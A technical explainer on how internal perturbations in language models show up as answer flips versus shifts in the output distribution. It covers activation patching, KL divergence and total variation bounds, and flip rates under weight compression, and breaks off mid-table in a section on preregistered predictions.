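# Whether discrete answers or continuous output distributions carry the effect of internal perturbations in language models

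## How a change inside a language model reaches its answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Researchers often study how a model arrives at its output by changing some of these activations partway through. They add noise, round the numbers off, or copy in values from a run on a different text, then examine the output.

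Researchers can measure the effect of a change inside a language model by how far the output probabilities move or by whether the model gives a different answer. These measures can disagree, since the answer can change when the probabilities barely move and stay the same when they move a good deal. Following a single changed activation to the output explains part of this disagreement, but not all of it.

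### From activation to token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, and that vector is the beginning of the *residual stream*: the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from the same and earlier positions but never from later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both write by addition, so the final vector at a position is a sum,

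$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell} (a_\ell + m_\ell),$$

where $x_0$ is the token's initial vector and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of attention and MLP in layer $\ell$.

Suppose someone adds a small vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer 10 of a 30-layer model. Later layers only add to the stream, so $\delta$ is still part of the sum at the end. But layers 11 to 30 now receive a slightly different vector, so their outputs change too. These changes can amplify $\delta$ or partly cancel it, and attention can carry them to later positions.

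The last steps, as Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe them in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, begin with a normalisation, which centres the final vector and divides it by its standard deviation. A matrix called the unembedding then turns the result into one score per token, the *logit*. In the smallest GPT-2 model this step goes from 768 numbers to 50,257. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities,

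$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}},$$

and together these probabilities make up the *output distribution*. Under *greedy decoding* the model emits whichever token has the highest probability.

Softmax is smooth, so a tiny change in the logits makes a tiny change in the probabilities. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, so its choice changes only when another token's logit becomes the highest.

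An internal change can also act through the normalisation step, which is less obvious. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in the final MLP of several models, from GPT-2 up to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, that write almost entirely into directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. Their output makes the vector longer, so the normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together. This flattens the probabilities but leaves the order of the tokens almost unchanged. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that holding the three strongest such neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average values lowered the entropy of the distribution (a measure of how spread out it is) by more than 3%, but changed the model's prediction loss by only 0.1%. These models are old and small, but the results show that some components affect a model's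 confidence and hardly affect its choice.

Many experiments examine only the first token of the model's answer. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), for instance, the researchers perturbed the attention and MLP outputs in every layer over one sentence of the prompt. They then asked the model a question with two possible answers and took the token with the highest logit as its answer, without having it generate any text.

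### Margin, flip, KL divergence and total variation

In an example with invented logits, a model can emit only three tokens, and an internal change lowers one logit by 0.1 and raises another by 0.1.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2.0 | 0.4902 | 1.9 | 0.4435 |
| Rome | 1.9 | 0.4435 | 2.0 | 0.4902 |
| London | 0.0 | 0.0663 | 0.0 | 0.0663 |

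The *margin* is the leading token's logit minus the runner-up's. It is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, because the difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. Here the margin is 0.1 nats before the change.

A *flip* is a change of the chosen token, or of the final answer, between the original run and the perturbed one. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, writes the condition in terms of the margin: the runner-up takes over when the gap moves against the leader by more than the margin. In the table the gap moved 0.2 nats towards Rome and the margin was 0.1, so the token flips from Paris to Rome. (A token from further down the list can overtake the leader too.)

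*KL divergence* is the average log ratio of the original probabilities $p$ to the perturbed ones $q$, weighted by the original ones:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} = 0.4902(0.1) + 0.4435(-0.1) + 0.0663(0) \approx 0.0047 \text{ nats}.$$

It is zero only if the two distributions are equal. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the amount of probability that has moved. Here it is $\tfrac12(0.0467 + 0.0467 + 0) \approx 0.047$, all of which moved from Paris to Rome.

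The answer has changed from Paris to Rome, but the KL divergence is only about 0.005 nats. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model's probability of answering "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.85. If "no" takes up the rest, the KL divergence is 0.051 nats, about eleven times the figure for the flip from Paris to Rome, and the total variation is 0.10. The margin falls from 2.9 to 1.7 nats, so the answer is still "yes". This change is much larger than the first by KL divergence, but a count of flips would include only the first.

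If a perturbation changes the greedy token given the same preceding text, the KL divergence between the original and perturbed output distributions must be above zero. *ProvenAI* (2026) shows that the converse is false with a counterexample in which two distributions have the same top token but a KL divergence of 0.092 nats. When the token does change, how small the divergence can be depends on the margin between the top two tokens.

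For longer texts, researchers average these quantities over token positions, which turns the flip into a flip rate. They use *teacher forcing*, scoring both runs on the same fixed text so that the prefix is identical at every position. Otherwise the two runs would have different prefixes after the first flip, and every later difference would combine the effect of the original disturbance with the effect of the changed text.

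### Activation patching

Adding noise shows that a model is sensitive at some point in its computation. To find which activations carry a particular piece of information, researchers mostly use *activation patching*, in which they copy an activation from one run into another and measure how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs.

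1. In the *clean run* the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the answer is "Paris", and the experimenter stores its activations.
2. In the *corrupted run* it reads "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome".
3. In the *patched run* it reads "The Colosseum is in" again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with the stored value from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the patched run gives "Paris", the copied activation was enough to transfer whatever distinguishes the two prompts. In an example with a slightly longer prompt, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), who built a teaching tool called *PatchLens*, copied the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower" into the Colosseum run, and the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". When they applied the unembedding directly to that vector, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third, so the later layers still had to transform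 the vector to produce "Paris".

Researchers can also patch activations from a corrupted run into a clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that this tests which activations the model needs to keep its answer, while patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests which ones suffice to restore it.

Usually a patch does something in between, and then the experimenter needs a score. The common one is the *logit difference*, the logit of one named answer minus that of another, whichever token happens to lead. Dividing the improvement by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs gives the *recovery*:

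$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

In an invented example, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that brings the difference to −1 has a recovery of 0.375, and the model still answers "Rome". A patch that brings it to +1 has a recovery of 0.625, and the model answers "Paris" if no other token has a higher logit. A score that checks only whether the model answers "Paris" is 0 for the first patch and 1 for the second.

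Researchers regularly score internal changes both by the model's answer and by continuous measures of its output, and the two kinds of score can single out different components. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that uses both. Its track for finding the parts of a model that perform a task uses the logit difference, while its track for finding where a model stores a particular variable mostly checks whether the output tokens match a prediction. In one test, the model reads "17+25=" while the experimenter replaces the part thought to hold the carried 1 with its value from "30+47=", a sum in which nothing carries. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer 32, so it's natural to score the test by whether it does.

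### What is in dispute

Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the token with the highest probability, so the token cannot change unless the distribution does. Within a single step, the token and the distribution therefore can't be rival causes. People can reasonably disagree about which measure registers the effect of a change inside the model, whether the model responds gradually or in a step, and whether the token or the distribution passes the effect on to later text.

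After choosing a token, the model appends it to the input and runs again. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) explains that the next input vector depends only on which token was chosen, so it is the same whether the model chose "Paris" with probability 0.49 or 0.99. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) concludes that whatever else the hidden state represented is lost during decoding.

This goes slightly too far, because there is a second route. Attention layers store vectors for each position, called keys and values, and later positions go on reading them. In *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) the researchers swap these stored vectors between a base model and its fine-tuned version for the first *k* positions, hold the text fixed, and still look for shifts in the next-token distributions further on. With the text fixed, the swap can only act through the store. So an activation that someone changes early in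 the network can influence later text without any flip. A change to the output of the very last layer can't, since no later position reads that output; under greedy decoding it has to flip a token or it vanishes. (If the system samples instead, drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities, any shift in the distribution changes the odds.)

Three positions are on offer.

**The flip is the effect that matters, and some distributional scores can miss it.** Felicio points out that a company that stores a model's outputs for reuse, or checks a new version against an old one, needs to know how many decisions changed. Heimersheim and Nanda, who generally advise against discrete scores, concede that in some sense accuracy is what we care about. Felicio also gives a mathematical reason to distrust KL divergence. For a small disturbance, the margin moves in proportion to the disturbance's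 size, but KL grows only with the square, so it looks negligible early. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) gives an example. Its KL values across 48 patched pairs were around $10^{-8}$, too small to be useful, so the researchers left them out and reported what share of the five most probable tokens remained in the top five after the patch. That overlap fell from 0.97 in the first layers to about 0.67 by layer 32. It isn't a count of flips, though, and at such small divergences only tokens with almost equal probabilities can have changed places. The complaint also doesn't apply to every distributional score, since Felicio finds that total variation tracks the flip rate closely.

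On one view, an answer flips when a continuous change in the model's output crosses a threshold. The flip is real, but it depends as much on where the model started as on what the intervention did. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that many components usually contribute to an answer, and that a discrete score can attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to push the total over the threshold. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) studies how personal attributes move a model's choice between two people in a medical allocation task, and starting points matter a lot in its results. When told about a caregiver, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest average probability shift of any model and attribute in the study, but its flip rate was only 0.19 because in some cases it started too far below the 0.5 threshold to cross it. GPT-5-mini had a flip rate of 0.81.

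A step-like curve in a patching study can come from a gradual change inside the model. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) patches activations to make models give the newer of two answers to a question whose answer has changed over time. The flip rate is nearly flat over the first 60% of the layers, then climbs to its peak within a narrow late band. The paper interprets this as the sign of a single, localised direction, which may be right. But the curve would look the same if the margin between the two answers moved steadily from the first layer onward and crossed zero late. Only measuring the margin at each layer could distinguish these explanations.

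Only the whole output distribution shows the full effect of a perturbation. Yang and colleagues argue that flip rates discard information at the decision boundary, and they found KL divergence far better at detecting real effects of prompt edits. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) reports that even when the decision did not change, probabilities shifted by an average of 3% to 9% in one group of models and 6% to 16% in another. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) used KL divergence to score activation patches for a more practical reason: the model under study recalled so few of the facts (65 of 21,919 prompts passed the check) that there were hardly any correct answers to flip.

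The usual objection to KL divergence is that it also picks up irrelevant variation, as Heimersheim and Nanda note. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) avoided this problem by changing only details that provably don't matter. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and mentioned the floor area of the laboratory, which they varied from 10 to 80 m². The model correctly answered 36 J every time, but the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 nats between the smallest floor and the largest, making it about 2.8 times less probable. On a set of 20 similar problems, switching off four attention heads in layer 16 removed nearly all of the drop, while random disturbances of the same size removed about 2%. The flip rate for the floor-area problem would have been zero, because the answer never changed. However, Mishra and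 colleagues tracked the probability of one answer, not a divergence over the whole distribution, so their result supports using a continuous score but leaves open whether it has to cover every token.

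## How small a divergence can accompany a flipped answer

In the invented example above, a model's answer flipped from Paris to Rome at a KL divergence of about 0.005 nats. A flip can occur at a far smaller divergence, but only if the top two tokens started with nearly equal probabilities. Those two probabilities determine the exact minimum divergence required for a flip.

### Why the margin moves faster than KL

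Let $z_v$ be the logit of token $v$ in the original run and $\Delta z_v$ the amount by which an internal change moves it. If token 1 leads and token 2 is the runner-up, the margin between them moves by exactly $\Delta z_1 - \Delta z_2$. Halve every logit change and the movement of the margin halves too. Written for any competitor $j$, the earlier condition for a flip becomes

$$\Delta z_j - \Delta z_1 > z_1 - z_j.$$

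Two papers on low-precision arithmetic, *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) and *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), start from this condition. It does not depend on what changed the logits, so it applies equally to noise and to a patched activation.

KL responds differently. Adding $\Delta z_v$ to each logit multiplies each probability by $e^{\Delta z_v}$, after which softmax rescales them all to sum to one. The perturbed probability is therefore

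$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)\,e^{\Delta z_v}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\Delta z}]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_p$ is an average weighted by the original probabilities. Taking the logarithm of $p(v)/q(v)$ and averaging it gives an identity, which *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* states as a theorem:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln \mathbb{E}_p[e^{\Delta z}] - \mathbb{E}_p[\Delta z].$$

For small changes the first term is the mean of $\Delta z$, plus half its variance, plus terms of third order and higher. The mean cancels, which leaves

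$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z).$$

So halving the logit changes divides KL by four. KL has no term proportional to the change itself because it reaches its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. In the Paris example, the logit changes were −0.1, +0.1 and 0. Their variance under the original probabilities is 0.0093, and half of that is 0.0047, which matches the full calculation.

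With only two tokens, the variance is $p_1p_2$ times the square of the change in the margin. Near a tie, $p_1p_2$ is about a quarter, so KL is about one eighth of the squared change. Erasing a margin of 0.1 nats produces a KL of about 0.00125 nats. Erasing a margin of 0.01 nats, which is ten times smaller, produces a KL about a hundred times smaller, or 0.0000125 nats.

This ignores the higher-order terms, but Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove a version that includes them. They define the span of a logit change as its largest entry minus its smallest, and show that KL is at most the span squared divided by eight, whatever the vocabulary. They also show that the greedy token can't change while the span is smaller than the margin. A change with a span just over 0.1 nats can therefore flip a token with a margin of 0.1 if it raises the runner-up's logit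 by more than 0.1 relative to the top token's, and its KL is at most about 0.00125 nats. When they ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic, the average KL was about 0.00001 nats and three of 500 first tokens changed, all on prompts with a margin below 0.25.

Felicio carries the argument from a single token to a flip rate. Suppose that a share $\rho x$ of all positions has a margin below $x$, for small $x$, and that a disturbance moves the margin by $\Delta g$, up as often as down and regardless of how large the margin was. A position flips if the movement is towards the runner-up and larger than the margin, so

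$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac12\,\rho\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|.$$

For example, if one position in a thousand has a margin below 0.01 nats, then $\rho$ is 0.1, and an average movement of 0.05 nats flips 0.25% of tokens. The average movement grows with the square root of KL, so cutting KL a hundredfold should cut flips only tenfold. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* gives a similar rule of thumb, that the chance of a flip is roughly the chance that the margin is smaller than the typical logit error. The paper presents this as an approximation because real logit errors are neither independent nor normally distributed.

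### The least KL that can change the top token

The square-root argument covers small changes. When the model is confident, the smallest divergence that can accompany a flip is the minimum KL over all perturbed distributions in which the original top answer is tied or overtaken.

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two highest probabilities in the original distribution $p$. To bring the runner-up level with the leader at the smallest KL divergence, give both tokens the average, $(p_1+p_2)/2$, and leave all other probabilities unchanged. KL equals a fixed quantity minus $\sum_v p(v)\ln q(v)$, where $q$ is the new distribution, so minimizing KL means maximizing this sum. If the runner-up is ahead in $q$, moving a little probability back to the original leader raises the sum, because the leader has the larger weight $p_1$ and the lower probability in $q$. The two tokens are therefore tied at the minimum.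 Given a tie, the divergence is smallest when the pair's combined probability and every other token's probability stay at their original values.

Putting that distribution into the definition of KL gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\min} = p_1 \ln\frac{2p_1}{p_1+p_2} + p_2 \ln\frac{2p_2}{p_1+p_2}.$$

Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, proves this formula for speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them. Here $p$ belongs to the large model and $q$ to the small one, and the formula gives the divergence below which the two must agree on the top token. Sharma also proves that a lower-ranked token never needs less divergence to take the lead than the second-ranked token does. Strictly, the minimum divergence produces a tie, and overtaking requires more, though the extra amount can be arbitrarily small.

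The values in the table come from putting invented probabilities into Sharma's formula.

| Top two probabilities | Margin (nats) | Least KL for a tie (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.0002 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.020 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.368 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.637 |

A model that splits its probability 51 to 49 between two tokens can change its answer at a KL divergence of about 0.0002 nats. At 90 to 10, the change requires about 0.368 nats, roughly 1,800 times as much. If the remaining 0.1 is spread over many tokens, a flip requires a larger divergence because the runner-up starts further behind. So 0.368 nats is the minimum for any flip away from a token with probability 0.9.

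A confident greedy answer therefore cannot flip at near-zero KL, provided that the KL and the answer are taken at the same position, with the same preceding text and the same set of tokens. If someone reports a KL of 0.001 and a flip away from a token that had probability 0.9, the KL and the flip must come from different distributions. The KL might be an average over many positions, most of which barely changed.

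Sharma computed the smallest divergence that can accompany a changed token at every step as two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, generated 128 tokens for each of 500 chat prompts. The median was 0.56 nats for the 1.7B model and 0.62 for the 4B model, but at one step in twenty the minimum was at most 0.006 and 0.007 nats, respectively. A small divergence therefore guarantees the same token at most steps, but not at the minority of steps where the model was close to undecided.

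The minimum KL that can accompany a flip also has an upper limit of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. Even if the model puts practically all its probability on one token, cutting that token to one half and moving the rest to a competitor gives a KL of no more than $\ln 2$. A KL above this level is therefore compatible with a flip, however concentrated the original distribution is.

Some papers compute KL with the roles reversed, weighting the log ratio by the perturbed probabilities instead of the original ones. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) derives the corresponding threshold for an image classifier:

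$$-\ln\!\left(1-(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2\right).$$

For near-ties, the direction of the KL divergence makes almost no difference. The gap widens as the original answer becomes more confident. For a split of 0.9 and 0.1, the minimum divergence needed for a flip is 0.368 nats in the original direction and 0.511 in the reverse. For 0.99 and 0.01, the minimums are 0.637 and 1.61. The reversed minimum grows without limit as the runner-up's original probability approaches zero. A confident answer can't flip at near-zero KL in either direction, but a cutoff calculated for one direction doesn't apply to the other.

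The minimum KL divergence needed to tie the top two tokens depends on their combined probability as well as their logit margin. For a fixed margin, the minimum is exactly proportional to that combined probability. Suppose the leader has probability 0.05, the runner-up has 0.02, and the other 0.93 is spread over thousands of tokens. The margin is 0.92 nats, yet a divergence of only 0.0066 nats is enough for a tie. If the same two tokens kept the same ratio but held all the probability between them, a tie would require 0.095 nats.

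### What total variation and averages guarantee

Total variation gives a simpler condition. Felicio proves that the top token can change only if total variation is at least half the *probability margin*, $\delta = p_1 - p_2$.

Suppose the leader is token 1 and after the change some token $j$ has at least as high a probability, so $q(j) \ge q(1)$. The original lead of token 1 over $j$ was at least $\delta$, because $j$ was no higher than the runner-up. Hence

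$$\delta \le p(1) - p(j) \le \big[p(1)-q(1)\big] + \big[q(j)-p(j)\big].$$

The second step holds because the right side adds $q(j)-q(1)$, which isn't negative. The first bracket is the probability token 1 loses, and the second is the probability token $j$ gains. Total variation equals both the sum of all losses and the sum of all gains, so neither bracket can exceed it. Therefore $\delta \le 2\,\mathrm{TV}$.

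This explains why the answer stayed "yes" in the earlier case, where the probability of "yes" fell from 0.95 to 0.85. If "no" held the rest, the probability margin was 0.90, so a flip required at least 0.45 of the probability to move, and only 0.10 did. In the Paris example, the margin was 0.047, so a flip required at least 0.023, and twice that amount moved. The minimum of half the margin cannot be raised in general, because the smallest change that produces a tie in Sharma's proof moves exactly that much.

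*Pinsker's inequality*, a standard result in information theory, connects this to KL. It states that

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

Combined with Felicio's lemma, it means that a flip requires a KL divergence of at least $\delta^2/2$. This bound is slightly below the exact minimum. For a split of 0.9 and 0.1, the bound is 0.32 nats and the exact minimum is 0.368, but for 0.6 and 0.4 they are 0.0200 and 0.0201. Sharma shows that no bound based on the probability margin alone can be much better when the divergence is small.

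The rule predates its use on language models. *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (2019) used it to certify that small changes to an image couldn't change a classifier's prediction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) had already proved a similar threshold, also set by the top two probabilities, for a family of divergences that has KL as a limiting case.

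All this concerns one distribution at a time, whereas papers usually report averages. Felicio extends the lemma to averages by splitting the positions at some probability margin $h$. Positions below $h$ might all flip. A position at or above $h$ can flip only if its total variation is at least $h/2$, and an average total variation of $\overline{\mathrm{TV}}$ leaves room for at most a share $2\,\overline{\mathrm{TV}}/h$ of such positions. So

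$$\text{flip rate} \le F(h) + \frac{2\,\overline{\mathrm{TV}}}{h},$$

where $F(h)$ is the share of positions with a margin below $h$. If 3% of positions have a margin below 0.1 and the average total variation is 0.002, at most 7% of tokens can have flipped. This is a worst case, and Felicio's compressed models typically reached about a sixth of it.

Yu (2026), in *Vernier*, gives a bound of the same kind in terms of KL. The study takes causal-reasoning questions and replaces the names in them with placeholders, so that a question about a husband and an alarm becomes one about $X_2$ and $X_3$. The correct answer stays the same, but the models often change theirs. Let $G$ be the average KL between the two answer distributions, taken in both directions and averaged, and suppose every question has a probability margin of at least $\gamma$. Then

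$$\Pr[\text{flip}] \le \frac{\sqrt{2G}}{\gamma}.$$

A flip needs a total variation of at least $\gamma/2$, Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to the square root of half the KL divergence, and the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average. Together, these imply that at most 10% of the answers can differ when $G = 0.0002$ and $\gamma = 0.2$. With the same $\gamma$ and $G = 0.02$, the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer limits how many answers can differ.

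The same premises give a better bound. Each flip requires a KL of at least $\gamma^2/2$, so if the average KL is $G$, the answers to at most a fraction $2G/\gamma^2$ of the questions can flip. This is the square of Yu's bound, so it is tighter whenever Yu's bound is below one. In the first example, the bound falls from 10% to 1%.

The more serious weakness is the assumption that every question has a margin of at least $\gamma$. Yu acknowledges that nearly tied answers can violate it, and bases the paper's conclusions on other tests. Felicio's term $F(h)$ is one way to repair this, since it counts the nearly tied cases separately and allows all of them to flip. When margins are small, though, that term makes up most of the bound, so one can infer little from the average divergence about how many answers changed.

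### Exact ties and answer options with little probability

The earlier rule that a flip requires a KL above zero holds only when a single token has the highest probability. If two tokens tie for the highest probability, Sharma's formula gives a minimum of zero. Greedy decoding still has to output one of them, so the program needs a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary. Two programs with different tie-breaking rules can output different tokens from identical distributions.

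Two tokens would hardly ever tie in exact arithmetic, but many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with few significant digits. Felicio notes that logits in this format fall on a grid with steps of 0.0625 to 0.25 nats, so two tokens whose exact logits differ by 0.03 may be stored as the same value, and that ties are common enough to distort measurements at the smallest disturbances. A flip at a tied position reveals almost nothing about the disturbance, because any push in the right direction, however slight, would have caused it.

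A second exception arises in multiple-choice tests, where researchers often compare only the permitted options, A and B, and take the more probable one as the answer. The *label mass*, the total probability of the permitted options, can be very low if the model is likely to write something else first, such as "The answer is".

Suppose A has probability 0.006 and B has 0.004, and an internal change swaps them while the other 0.99 stays as it was. The recorded answer flips from A to B. Over the full vocabulary the divergence is

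$$0.006\ln\frac{0.006}{0.004} + 0.004\ln\frac{0.004}{0.006} \approx 0.0008 \text{ nats}.$$

Rescaling the probabilities of A and B to sum to one changes them from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, which gives a divergence of 0.081 nats. This is 100 times the full-vocabulary KL because the label mass is 0.01. In general, when the probabilities of all other tokens stay the same, the full-vocabulary KL is the rescaled KL multiplied by the label mass.

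A strong preference between the options can therefore reverse with a tiny full-vocabulary KL. With a label mass of 0.01 and a preference of 90 to 10, moving to a tie produces a KL of 0.0037 nats over the full vocabulary and 0.368 nats over the two options alone. This is consistent with the conclusion about confident greedy answers, because other tokens hold 99% of the probability and the greedy token was probably neither A nor B. The answer here comes from comparing only A and B, while the KL is computed over the full vocabulary.

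Yu restricts KL to the permitted answers, though for a different reason. The two versions of a question contain different names, so the model will give different probabilities to continuations that repeat those names, and a full-vocabulary KL would count that harmless variation as disagreement. However, rescaling the permitted answers' probabilities to sum to one hides any change in their total. If A and B rise from 0.006 and 0.004 to 0.3 and 0.2, while the probability of every other token shrinks in proportion, the model goes from answering immediately 1% of the time to doing so half the time. The rescaled KL is exactly zero, while the full-vocabulary KL is about 0.64 nats.

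### Large divergences without a flip

KL can be far larger than in the "yes" example without the answer flipping. If a model's top two probabilities go from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.55 and 0.45, the KL is about 0.54 nats, more than 400 times the KL needed to erase a 0.1-nat margin between two tokens, yet the model still outputs the same token. Its margin has fallen from 4.6 nats to 0.2, so a second, much smaller disturbance could now flip the answer.

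KL can also be large because the model has become more certain of the answer it already gave. If the probabilities of two answers go from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9999 and 0.0001, the KL is about 3.0 nats, because the second answer has lost nearly all of its 0.4 probability. KL can grow without limit in this way, so no value of it proves that the answer changed. Total variation can't exceed one, and in this example it is 0.40.

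Rescaling the logits shows the difference between the two measures most clearly. Felicio points out that dividing the logits of both runs by the same positive number, the *temperature*, leaves every flip unchanged, because it never changes which token is highest. It does change the KL. If two tokens with a margin of 0.1 nats swap places, the KL is 0.005. At a temperature of 0.1, the margin becomes 1 nat and the same swap has a KL of 0.46. The divergence looks negligible in one case and large in the other only because the logits are scaled differently.

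## Flips and divergence under compression and rounding error

The bounds above limit how many answers can flip at a given divergence, but a real disturbance may flip far fewer. Felicio counted the flips in 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Compression reduces the memory or computation a model needs, usually by rounding its weights (the numbers it learned in training) to fewer bits or by setting some of them to zero. Most of these methods change weights rather than activations, but a changed weight alters every activation computed from it.

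Felicio made the copies using nine kinds of disturbance. Plain rounding, GPTQ and AWQ store weights with fewer bits, while KV-cache quantization rounds the keys and values stored for attention. Magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT set some weights to zero. Felicio also removed layers from some models and added random noise to the weights of others.

The texts were school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), a mix of GSM8K problems and MMLU questions translated into Portuguese, model-written continuations of Wikipedia excerpts, and the original Wikipedia text. Felicio scored each copy by teacher forcing.

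### Flips per unit of divergence

The flip rate was almost equal to the average total variation, with no constant fitted to the data. The median ratio of flip rate to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. So if compression moves 2% of a model's probability on average, about 2.1% of its top tokens change.

The relation between KL and flips, by contrast, varied with the model and corpus. For a single model on a single corpus, flips grew roughly with the square root of KL, as expected from the earlier argument about small changes, and all nine kinds of disturbance stayed within 5.5% of one curve. But the share of tokens that flipped, divided by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and corpora. At an average KL of 0.01 nats, between 1.3% and 5.7% of tokens would flip. Changing only the corpus changed this ratio by a factor of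 1.6 to 2.6.

Most of this variation comes from averaging KL over tokens before taking the root. In the invented example below, two compressed models have the same average KL over four tokens.

| | KL at each token (nats) | Mean KL | Root of the mean | Mean of the roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.04, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

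At a single token, total variation is roughly proportional to the square root of KL, and in Felicio's data it was about half that root. Model A therefore has an average total variation of about 0.05 and model B about 0.025. Over a long text with the same pattern, A would flip about twice as many tokens as B, even though their mean KL is the same.

GSM8K resembles model B because most tokens in a worked solution are nearly certain and a few contribute most of the divergence. On GSM8K, the mean of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ across tokens was 0.38 times the square root of the mean KL, compared with 0.75 times on the Wikipedia text. Differences in this ratio accounted for 70% of the variation in flips per $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, measured on a logarithmic scale.

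This matters mainly when someone compares figures from different reports. Felicio compared the divergences of all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When the two copies came from different models and corpora, the copy with more flips had the lower KL in 10.8% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3%. When they came from the same model and corpus, the copy with more flips had the lower KL in only 0.2% of pairs.

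Because of the square root, improvements in KL are also proportionally larger than improvements in decisions. Google's Gemma-3 models come in versions trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding. Rounding these versions produced 0.29 to 0.57 times as much KL as rounding the ordinary models, but 0.55 to 0.77 times as many flips.

### Why the ratio is close to one

Felicio's inequality from the previous section is too loose to explain the ratio. The explanation lies in how common different margins are.

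Suppose that only two tokens compete at each position and that margins of every size are equally common, with density $\rho$ per nat. A small change $\Delta g$ in the margin moves $p_1p_2|\Delta g|$ of probability. Averaging over positions gives

$$\overline{\mathrm{TV}} \approx \rho\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g| \int_0^\infty p_1p_2\,dg = \tfrac12\,\rho\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|.$$

The integral is one half because $p_1p_2$ is the derivative of $p_1$ with respect to the margin, and $p_1$ rises from one half at a tie toward one as the margin grows. The result equals the earlier estimate of the flip rate, so the ratio is one.

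Neither assumption holds in real models. Large margins are rarer than small ones, which lowers total variation relative to flips. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which raises total variation relative to flips. Both effects are strongest where the model spreads its probability widely, so they largely cancel.

Felicio tested this explanation with a simulation that started from the original models' probabilities. It added *isotropic noise*, meaning independent random noise of the same typical size, to each logit until the KL matched that of a compressed copy. The simulation used no measured flips, yet its predicted ratio had a median error of about 3%. This is good evidence that compression moves logits much as undirected noise would, at least for counting flips.

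The models ran in bfloat16 (BF16), and two tokens tied exactly for first place in a median of 1.16% of greedy decoding steps (range 0.15% to 6.21% across models and corpora). Felicio therefore recomputed the model's last step in 32-bit arithmetic for every analysis of margins.

The square-root relation holds up to a KL of about 0.25 nats. Above that, the flip rate rises faster than it predicts. When Felicio rounded weights to 2 bits, 94% to 100% of tokens flipped, so no formula that keeps growing with KL could fit. Total variation still predicted the flip rate to within 25%.

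### Predictions registered in advance

Felicio chose most of the analyses after seeing some results, but registered two sets of predictions before generating the data. One set was about how eight models from the main study would behave on a new corpus of Python programs.

| Prediction for the code corpus | Models that met it |
|---|---|
| Flips grow with KL at a power between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 |
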